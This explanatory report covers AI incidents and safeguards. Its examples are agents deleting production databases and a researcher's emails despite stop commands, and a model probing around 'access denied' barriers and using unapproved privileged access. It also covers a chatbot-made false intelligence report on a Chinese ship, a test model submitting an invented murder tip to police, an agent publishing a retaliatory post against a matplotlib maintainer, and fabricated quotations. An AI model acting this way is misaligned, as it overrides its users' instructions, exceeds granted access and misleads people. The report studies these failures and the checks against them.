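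Written restrictions did not prevent the deletions in either of the database cases. Huang describes a similar failure, in which a researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent several stop commands from her phone, until she shut down the program. A limit in the email system or the database applies even when the model has lost an instruction or does not follow it.

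### Rates of destructive actions in newer models

AI companies test for such behaviour and publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The OpenAI figures below come from the GPT-6 Astra card, and the Anthropic figures from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the Claude Mythos Preview card.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: destructive actions in workplace software | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.0% |
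| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.0% |
| Anthropic: destructive actions on production systems | Claude Opus 4.5, 25.0% | Claude Mythos Preview, 0.8% |
| Anthropic: coding sessions in which testers wrote the start of the model's output | Claude Opus 4.6, 40–48% | Claude Mythos Preview, 18–25% |

The later model did better wherever there was room to improve. The tests are designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't reflect everyday use. OpenAI's workplace tasks, for example, had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, though each task also had a safe solution. The rates also can't be compared between companies, because the tests differ.

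The policy on asking first helped Sol, the older OpenAI model, a good deal, but replacing Sol with Astra helped more. The policy cut Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes, which include leaked data and unauthorised messages, from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's rate without the policy was 3.4%. The two remedies were about equal only for unauthorised transactions, where the policy cut Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's rate without it was 6.8%. However, the policy is only a written instruction, and an agent at PocketOS violated instructions of this kind.

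Progress has been uneven. OwnYourAI reproduces OpenAI's scores for avoiding destructive actions, which rose with every release from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, although the rates were low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* collects complaints from July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access, and in another case the agent reported that it had mistakenly run destructive tests that cleared database tables.

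GPT-6 Astra followed in September. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In simulated coding work at OpenAI, it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, similar to what the PocketOS agent did with the token.

An agent that deletes no databases in testing may still delete some in ordinary use, because a limited number of tests can easily miss a rare mistake. If the true rate in ordinary use were one deletion per 100,000 tasks, a million tasks would result in about ten deletions.

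### What would have stopped the damage

Limiting the agents' credentials would have changed the most. If the PocketOS agent's token had worked only for web addresses, its request would have been refused. With narrower permissions, Kiro would have had to wait for other engineers to approve its plan. If the accounting agent could only have proposed corrections, its loop would still have wasted money but would not have altered live transactions. After Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a related change, the automatic separation of development databases from live ones. If an agent deletes a development copy, its user loses some time, but the customers' data is unaffected.

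Separate backups don't prevent a deletion, but they can shorten the disruption it causes. PocketOS had them without knowing it, because Railway kept off-site copies. If PocketOS had been able to see and restore a backup itself, the deletion would have caused perhaps an hour's interruption instead of a weekend of emergency work. A backup must be on another disk and inaccessible with the agent's credentials, or the agent can delete it with a second command. Even then, restoring it loses any data customers entered after the last copy.

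Staged deletion first marks data as deleted and erases it later. Railway already gave people who deleted data through its dashboard 48 hours to change their minds, but it carried out commands from programs immediately. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so the same delay for programs would have let him undo it almost at once. Railway has since added that delay.

The delay protects data only from the kinds of deletion it covers. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume, so it does not start when an agent logs in to a database and empties the tables. The command that wiped Shumer's files skips the Mac's Trash folder. Every layer that can destroy data therefore needs its own way to recover it, which requires storage for the old data. Delays are also little use for actions that need to take effect immediately, such as a payment that must arrive today.

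Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that requirement. It makes a distracted person pause, but an agent that has just put the volume's identifier into a command can type the name just as easily. A code sent to someone's phone would work better, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

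The accounting agent had no spending limit. Churchill argues that software should check the limit before each paid call, because an alert arrives after the money is spent. At the average price per call, a $500 limit would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds. A spending limit would not have helped PocketOS, where a single command caused the damage.

Stopping on unexpected input would have ended two of these cases earliest. The PocketOS agent would have reported the credential mismatch, and the accounting agent would have passed the corrupted record to a person after the formatting tool failed. But much of an agent's usefulness comes from getting past small obstacles without help. A workable rule might let an agent retry harmless steps a few times but require it to stop before using a credential nobody gave it or writing to live data.

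### Are these ordinary failures of access control?

Amazon's defence of Kiro is essentially that a person or a simple script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, interprets the PocketOS incident similarly, criticising Railway for its all-powerful tokens and Crane's firm for storing one in its code. The fixes support this view. Railway delayed deletions and Amazon required a second engineer to review access to production systems, and neither fix involved changing a model.

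The argument starts in the right place but omits the agent's contribution. The token at PocketOS was a dormant fault. A script that met a credential mismatch would normally have stopped with an error instead of searching unrelated files for another key. Most engineers would have hesitated before deleting a disk to fix a login problem. Abdelwahab, whose company had a clear interest in blaming the customer's agent, fairly points out that people usually know staging and production are different even where the software treats them alike, and that an agent may not.

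Anthropic's tests also suggest that the model affects how often agents cause damage. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about thirty times as often as Claude Mythos Preview on the same test of production systems, a difference that access control can't explain. Broad permissions, by contrast, determine how much damage is possible.

Nobody has good figures on whether agents cause more such accidents than people doing the same work. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 344 verified cases in which agents harmed organisations between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them without an outside attacker. It covers only publicly reported incidents, and a fair comparison would also need the number of tasks agents completed safely and the number of databases engineers deleted by hand.

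## The AI-written intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an answer that an AI chatbot gave and helped to write up. The chatbot did nothing more than that, whereas in the database cases an agent carried out the harmful action itself. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

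### What CNN's sources described

An analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting by the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

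The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence behind the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

CNN relied on four unnamed people, not all of whom confirmed every detail. The counts below come from Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

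| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
| Military aircraft were in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | 1 |

Many other outlets covered the episode, but they relied on CNN, so their stories don't independently confirm it. Some details also changed in the retelling. For example, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources.

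The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions. A defence official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

Soon afterwards three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators also wanted to know whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed, but they gave no further details about the ship. In October two House Democrats cited the near-boarding in a letter to President Trump. The letter was mainly about Trump's own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military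 operations questioned by House duo*.

### What remains unknown

CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item or read too much into a real one. Some vacuum pumps and high-strength metal tubes, for instance, can be used both in ordinary industry and for enriching uranium. Comparing the report with the manifest would expose an invented item, but it would take a specialist to judge an ambiguous one.

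It is also not known which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government one. Accounts differ on how it got the secret material. Most say the chatbot itself combined public information with the government's signals intelligence, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it both. If the chatbot retrieved the intercepts, the analyst may never have read the evidence behind its conclusion, whereas an analyst who supplied them already had that evidence at hand.

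The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the analyst did not detect the error. This is likely, because an analyst who had noticed it would probably not have sent the report. It is unclear whether the analyst checked the conclusion and missed the mistake or did not check at all, and whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out.

The most important unknown is what prompted the late review that stopped the operation. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before an armed boarding, its process includes a check that works, although very late. But the next false report may get through if this review happened only because one official had doubts.

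### How the error got past so many people

The chatbot was probably working from second-hand material, because the analyst asked about reporting on the manifest and may not have had the manifest. The analyst knew that the answer came from a chatbot, but once AI had rewritten it as a standard report, it looked like an analyst's work. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable.

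That trust made sense when a trained person had to spend time writing such a report, because the finished document was a rough sign that somebody had collected and weighed the evidence. AI can produce the same layout and tone without that work, so they are no longer a sign of it.

Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked into the report, so presumably nothing in the text had made it obvious. Readers did not have this information about the report's origin when they decided to act.

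The people planning the interception then had to work out where the ship was, how to reach it and how to board it. They could do this well without checking the claim about the cargo, just as the clinic's system correctly divided 3,000 by the wrong pack size. The preparations may have made the claim seem more credible, because someone who hears that aircraft are in the air may assume that somebody has checked it.

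By the usual scales, this chatbot had almost no autonomy. It took no action outside the conversation, and a person decided what to do with each of its answers. The episode still counts as a failure of correction because the analyst, who was best placed to find the mistake, passed the chatbot's answer on without the power to stop the operation, and the commanders who had that power were given only the conclusion. The analyst may have been influenced by automation bias. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more prone to this bias. Until officials went back to the underlying intelligence, each new approval meant only that intercepting the ship made sense if the report was true.

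The Maritime Executive takes the milder view that the episode was merely a misuse of resources, because officials caught the error in time. That is a fair description of the harm done. The potential harm is harder to judge, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, and the accusation caused a diplomatic grievance but no war. Intelligence services misidentified that cargo without AI. However, China had agreed to the inspection of the *Yinhe*, whereas in 2026 armed personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship during a regional war.

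### The Pentagon's push for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy intended to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, it ranges from planning campaigns to using weapons, with a separate project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. A memo quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* states the aim of giving AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel, "at all classification levels".

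Hegseth had also launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives personnel access to commercial AI models. The platform's advertised uses include deep research and formatting documents, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for both, though it isn't clear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. The Pentagon later announced, on 1 May, agreements to put models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks. One stated purpose, quoted in the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), is to "streamline data synthesis", which is close to what the chatbot was doing when it misidentified the cargo.

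The military has good reasons to want this. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that during the Iran war, AI tools sifted data and flagged possible targets far faster than people could. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that software enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials also worry about falling behind China. An analyst who needs a day to assess each suspicious ship may not reach the one that is carrying weapons parts.

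Combining sources produced the false claim about the ship, but it can also prevent errors. In late February a US missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that sources familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people, although many had initially blamed AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says investigators found two central failures: the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and its systems did not share information. A tool that searched all those systems might have found the note and helped to prevent this much deadlier mistake.

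Speed mattered less in the ship's case, however. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so US forces could probably have followed it while someone checked the claim. Someone could also have checked the claim while the aircraft and boarding party were getting ready, which need not have delayed the operation.

Faster writing also leaves less time for checking. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI adoption was pressuring analysts to produce reports more quickly, according to The Indian Express. If analysts write three times as many reports, while the share of false ones and the number of reviewers stay the same, there will be three times as many false reports and reviewers will have a third of the time for each report. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but as Schuler notes, different organisations follow different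 safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

### What source labels and a second source would have changed

US intelligence agencies already have rules that address lost provenance. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from their own judgements. Directive 206 covers how finished reports cite those sources. It isn't publicly known whether these directives covered the ship report or whether the analyst followed them. The three senators argued that strong standards of this sort should keep AI errors out of any circulated report, especially one that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country.

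If the analyst had applied the directives strictly, he or she would have attributed the cargo claim to a chatbot's inference and stated in the report whether anyone had read the manifest. The first commander to see the report could then have asked for the manifest before sending any aircraft. A general label such as "produced with AI" would help less. If millions of people use AI to format their documents, most reports will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. The label needs to be attached to the claim that matters and show whether AI reached the conclusion or only tidied up the text.

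A rule requiring a second source would go further, because it would make someone test the claim. In an invented example, one in 1,000 of the ships that analysts ask about carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot flags 90% of those ships but also 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 ships, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only 8% of its alarms would be right. If a second source with the same error rates but independent errors also had to flag a ship, there would be 81 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 89% would be right. A single alarm about something very rare is therefore weak evidence, even from a fairly accurate system.

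The ship report might have passed a careless version of this rule because it drew on reporting about the manifest, open-source information and signals intelligence, which look like three sources. The rule is properly met only if at least two of them separately supported the claim about the cargo, without the chatbot's interpretation. A second chatbot working from the same material would be a poor substitute, since it might well make the same mistake.

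Requiring a second source would also let more real shipments through, 19 instead of 10 in the example. Commanders could limit this increase by requiring the second source only before a boarding, and sending aircraft to follow the ship after a single alarm. They can't undo an armed boarding, but they can call off a pursuit if the claim turns out to be false.

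## False information passed to the police, the press and medicine

The claim about the Chinese ship passed through an analyst before it reached anyone who could act on it. On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent an invented statement about a murder to the Philadelphia police without anyone reading it first, and a filter stopped it. Police forces, news outlets and medical journals also receive false statements from people, and have their own ways of catching them. But a technology news site and a medical journal each published false material that had come from AI or had already misled AI systems.

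### An invented tip about a murder

In an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carried them out. One was a page about an unsolved killing on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips to the police. At 11:27 p.m. the model filled in the tip form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model also left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had no way to reply.

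The model could reach a real tip line because the test ran on the live internet and its instructions did not forbid sending forms. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which broke its written rules, this model seems to have followed most or all of its own. The rule against entering personal data may explain why it left the contact fields blank, which made the tip look like any other anonymous one.

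In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor argues that the model treated anything not on its list of forbidden actions as acceptable. A human worker with the same list would still know not to send the police a made-up eyewitness account. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

A longer list might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal describes another test in which Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a third case, an unreleased research model was given a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Neither mistake is possible if the test has no connection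 to the live internet.

### Eighty-one days in the spam records

The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center, which receives tips and passes them to homicide detectives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police launch website to help find suspects in unsolved murders* (2019). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. PhillyVoice gives 8 October, but that was probably the date of a meeting between Anthropic and the police, which FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* places a day after the notification. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026)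 reports that the police looked in the site's records and found the tip only after Anthropic notified them.

Both organisations went public on 9 October. Anthropic wrote that this and similar cases "had minimal real-world impact" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that their own safeguards did not make the fabrication less serious. Anthropic is right about the harm, but the delay did no damage only because a spam filter caught the tip. Otherwise, detectives could have spent up to 81 days on it before anyone told them it was false.

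Detectives might not have spent long on the tip. The department told Engadget, for *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, that people vet every tip before passing it on, and that a tip is "a lead to assess – not an established fact". This one contained almost nothing to investigate. Its most misleading detail was the street name, which the model had copied from the page. The name would therefore have matched the case file, and a hurried reader might have thought the writer knew something. A tip that also described a face or a car could have led detectives to an innocent person.

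Officials did not explain why the filter flagged the message. The reason matters because the site is meant for anonymous tips. When the site launched, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a murdered man's father, who hoped it would help people who had information but didn't want to tell anyone in person. If the filter rejects vague messages without contact details, it probably also rejects some tips from real witnesses. One correct decision gives little indication of how many false tips the filter accepts or how many genuine ones it marks as spam.

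Anthropic stopped the automated test when it found the tip. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the company's tests, its new safeguards blocked every reported case, but those cases prompted the safeguards, so the next unexpected action will be a harder test. The cut-off also makes it harder to run the public tests that developers use to compare models' web searches, because they normally use the live internet. Customers' versions of Claude still have web access.

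The Trump administration said on the same day that it now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. In Philadelphia, a duty to report could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its message to the police. It would not have shortened the first 72 days, when the company didn't know about the tip either.

### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

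Five months earlier, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun had offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free and widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, turned the change down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new code contribution because its volunteers have limited time for review. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, adds that he had set this task aside for beginners. Writing it up took him longer than making the change himself would have, but a newcomer could learn from it. An agent that completed the task would take away that chance to learn.

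About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. These appeared mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where people had read his account or the full discussion of the code. The figure is his own impression of comments about himself, and people inclined to side with the agent may also have been more likely to share its post. But it is plausible that many readers judged the dispute by whichever version they saw first, since checking the other takes time.

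Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted a Meta researcher's emails in bulk. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file that both the owner and the agent can edit, so either the owner or the agent could have come up with the idea of an attack. The owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In Shambaugh's follow-up post, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the owner describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

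The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared and did not explain why. Anyone who wanted it stopped sooner had nobody to ask. When an agent has an identifiable operator, a person it harms can at least complain to someone who can shut it down.

### Quotations that Shambaugh never gave

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair that attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog. He had written none of them. One warned that false content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh had raised similar worries, so an editor who read the article without checking the blog would have had no reason to doubt the quotation. One of his readers wondered whether he had changed his post after the site quoted it.

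Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it. He guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations and that it invented some when it couldn't open the page. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that Benj Edwards, the reporter, later said he had been working in bed with a fever and had used an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract passages word for word. The OECD's incident record, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), also names ChatGPT, but its summary is labelled "AI generated". Edwards' account is compatible with Shambaugh's guess, but neither establishes which program produced the false quotations.

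Searching the blog post for each quotation would have exposed the problem within a minute or two. Software could run the same search before publication and reject any quotation whose exact words do not appear in the source. If the software can't open the source either, it should also reject the quotation. This is one of the few checks on written work that need no judgement, because it only compares the quoted words with the original.

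Ars Technica already required its writers to label AI-generated material, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. But a reporter who believes he is copying a person's own words has no reason to label them, and Edwards called his mistake unintentional.

Shambaugh found the false quotations and publicly asked for a correction. TheWrap reports that Ars Technica took the article down after two days, but a comment on Shambaugh's blog quotes a staff member of the site announcing on the Friday afternoon that it had been pulled. Most likely, the article was online for a few hours and the editor's note replaced it on the Sunday. In the note, which appears in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". Futurism's *Drawing Lines*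 confirmed that the site later dismissed Edwards.

The correction came quickly because the misquoted man was alive, followed the coverage and had an audience of his own. If the article had misquoted someone who never saw it, the invented quotes might still be online.

### A disease that does not exist

The third case began as a test. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a condition called bixonimania. They wrote two fake studies and posted them on a preprint server, a website for papers that other experts have not yet reviewed. The studies attributed the condition to staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, which draws on an article in the journal *Nature*.

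The jokes the team left in the papers should have warned any attentive reader. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes how the authors, their workplaces and their funding were all invented, with the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad" listed as funders.

An invented name is useful for tracing how information spreads. Nobody had written about bixonimania before the experiment, so every later mention must come from it, directly or indirectly. Xie and colleagues used a codeword for the same purpose, but a careful system had reason to reject bixonimania because it was a false medical claim.

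Chatbots did not reject the invented disease bixonimania. ChatGPT might have suggested it as a possible explanation for itchy eyes and pink eyelids, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Gavi names Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT.

The disease then entered the medical literature. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, reports that three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the fake papers as genuine. Their article appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, which retracted it after the hoax came to light.

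The three researchers may have found the papers through a chatbot or an ordinary search. If they had opened the papers, the funding statement alone should have kept them from citing the work. Readers of their article had less chance of noticing the problem, because a reference list gives authors, titles and dates but not funders. A chatbot's answer may omit the authors and title too. The original papers contained plain warning signs, but each copy left them out, much as the analyst's standard report left out the chatbot's part in the ship claim.

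The experiment probably overstates how easily two papers can change what a chatbot says about a familiar illness. Thousands of pages about diabetes would contradict a false claim about it, but no doctor had ever written that bixonimania was a myth. The result applies best to subjects with little written about them, such as rare diseases and new drugs, where people also have the fewest other sources to check.

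No one knows how many people received the false diagnosis. According to Legal Insurrection, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If one in 1,000 of them asked about sore eyes, and 1% of the answers mentioned bixonimania, 400 people a day would read about a disease that doesn't exist. Most would come to no harm, but some would have an infection that needed treatment. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* notes that some people consult a chatbot instead of a doctor, so no one would later check their diagnosis. The team's jokes warned people who read the papers, but patients who heard of the disease from a chatbot wouldn't have seen them.

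### Where the institutions' own checks worked

The police and matplotlib both stopped what the AI system sent them, and both assume that a submission may be worthless until someone has examined it. The police treat a tip as a lead to investigate. Matplotlib's maintainers review every proposed change, and when they looked further into the agent's improvement, they decided that it depended too much on the particular machine to be worth having, so they would have refused it no matter who had written it.

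Matplotlib's review process protected the software, but when Shambaugh did what the project asked of him as a reviewer, the agent attacked him on a blog whose posts no one reviewed. Institutions whose staff or volunteers reject agents' work under their own names may need to protect them from the response, for example by issuing refusals in the project's name.

Ars Technica and *Cureus* were more trusting. An editor normally assumes that a reporter has copied a quotation correctly, and a journal's reviewers assume that authors have read the papers they cite. These assumptions save a lot of work, since a reviewer might need a week to check all 40 references in a paper. They were also fairly safe when an invented quotation or reference usually meant that a person had lied, but a reporter or researcher can now pass one on in good faith.

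Neither organisation has to check everything to reduce this risk. A program can match quotations to their sources and confirm that a cited paper exists. The fake bixonimania papers would have passed the second check, however, because they did exist, and someone had to open them to see that they were fake.

### Conditions that help a false statement spread

People often blame four conditions for the spread of misinformation: a channel that accepts automatic submissions, repetition that looks like independent confirmation, missing information about where the claim came from, and corrections that don't spread as far as the claim. The table lists the two false or misleading accounts in Shambaugh's case separately.

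| Condition | Murder tip | Attack on Shambaugh | False quotations | Invented disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel open to automatic submissions | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Repetition that looks like confirmation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Missing provenance | Yes | Yes | No, but the source given was wrong | Lost in copying |
| Correction travels less far | No | For some readers | Probably not | Possibly |

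Open channels let false statements in but did not determine how far they spread. A machine could use the tip form and the agent's blog equally easily. A filter behind the form kept its message from reaching anyone, but the blog had no filter, and its message reached a large audience. The false quotations came in through a newsroom with editors. People uploaded the bixonimania papers by hand, and the open channel was the automatic collection of web text by companies that build chatbots.

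The law professor in PhillyVoice worries that as agents become common, even rare mistakes will add up to many false reports. If those reports get past a police filter, real witnesses wait longer for an answer. Requiring a login on open channels would keep out many agents, but it would also put off the frightened witnesses for whom Philadelphia built its site. Asking senders to prove that they are human would preserve their anonymity, but it would work only as long as agents can't pass the test.

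Repetition did real damage only in the medical case. A worried patient could have found two papers, two chatbots and a journal article that all mentioned bixonimania, and these would have looked like five sources even though they had a single origin. A false consensus among agents comes to look well supported in the same way. The two false accounts of Shambaugh appeared within days of each other, but they were about different things, so neither seemed to confirm the other. The murder tip was a single message, although the copied street name made it look somewhat better supported.

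Provenance helps only if it leads to something that a reader can check, and if somebody then checks it. The police had no way to trace an anonymous tip, and learned where it came from only because Anthropic told them. The Ars Technica article named the wrong source for its quotations, but the man it named could deny them, which is why the error lasted hours and not months. The bixonimania papers carried obvious signs of their origin, but at least three researchers and a journal missed them.

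The evidence that **corrections travel less far** is the weakest of the four. The murder tip went to a spam folder, but the news that it was false spread worldwide. The retracted article was probably online for an afternoon, and 404 Media, Futurism and TheWrap all covered the retraction, so the correction may well have reached more people than the false quotations did. However, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the commenters he saw still believed the agent after he had published his reply, which supports the claim.

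The server has removed both bixonimania papers and the journal has retracted the article, but a model trained on the old text keeps what it learned until its developer retrains it. A chatbot that searches the web before answering will now find many articles about the hoax, so the publicity may have corrected such chatbots better than the retraction did.

Journalists helped with all of these corrections because an AI model that writes to murder detectives is unusually newsworthy. The law professor's other examples of possible agent errors include mistakes in loan and benefit applications. If an agent enters the wrong income on one of those forms, no newspaper will report it, and the applicant may be the only person with a reason to look for the mistake.

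## Automated decisions on welfare, veterans' benefits and Medicare

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government assigned wrong incomes to hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, then demanded money back from them. The scheme, known as Robodebt, applied one fixed rule to everyone and did not use a model that learns from data.

Two newer American systems leave more of the work to people. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to gather and summarise medical evidence for disability claims. Medicare, the public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. In all three systems, correcting a wrong decision depends largely on the person who received it.

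### How income averaging works

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals from employers. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to look for people who under-reported, but a yearly total doesn't show when someone earned the money, so Robodebt divided the total equally among the fortnights.

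Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. They correctly report earning nothing while claiming. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$520 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the person appears to owe A$5,850 but owes nothing. The debt calculation is correct for the income it uses, but that income is wrong, just as the clinic's system divided correctly by the wrong pack size.

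Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But many recipients did not work standard hours, as Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt, explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). The method was especially prone to error for students, because the Australian tax year starts in July, in the middle of the academic year. If a student finished a course in November and started a full-time job in January, the study and the job fell in the same tax year.

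The method could also underestimate debts. Under the simplified rule, someone who was on benefits all year, earned A$400 every second fortnight and reported none of it would owe A$150 for each four weeks. Averaging would give a debt of only A$100, and the person would have no reason to appeal because the error was in their favour.

### From a mismatch to a demand

Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They could ask an employer for payslips and work out what the person had earned each fortnight, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. Robodebt removed most of that work, and at its height the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Each letter asked the recipient to confirm or correct the income. If the person didn't reply or couldn't document their earnings, the system used the average and raised a debt.

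The change moved the burden of proof from the department to the person, who now needed evidence that they did not owe money. Some of the debts were several years old, so an employer might have closed, a bank might charge for old statements, and the letter might go to an address the person had left. If the person did not reply, the system used the average, even though a missing reply was not evidence of their income.

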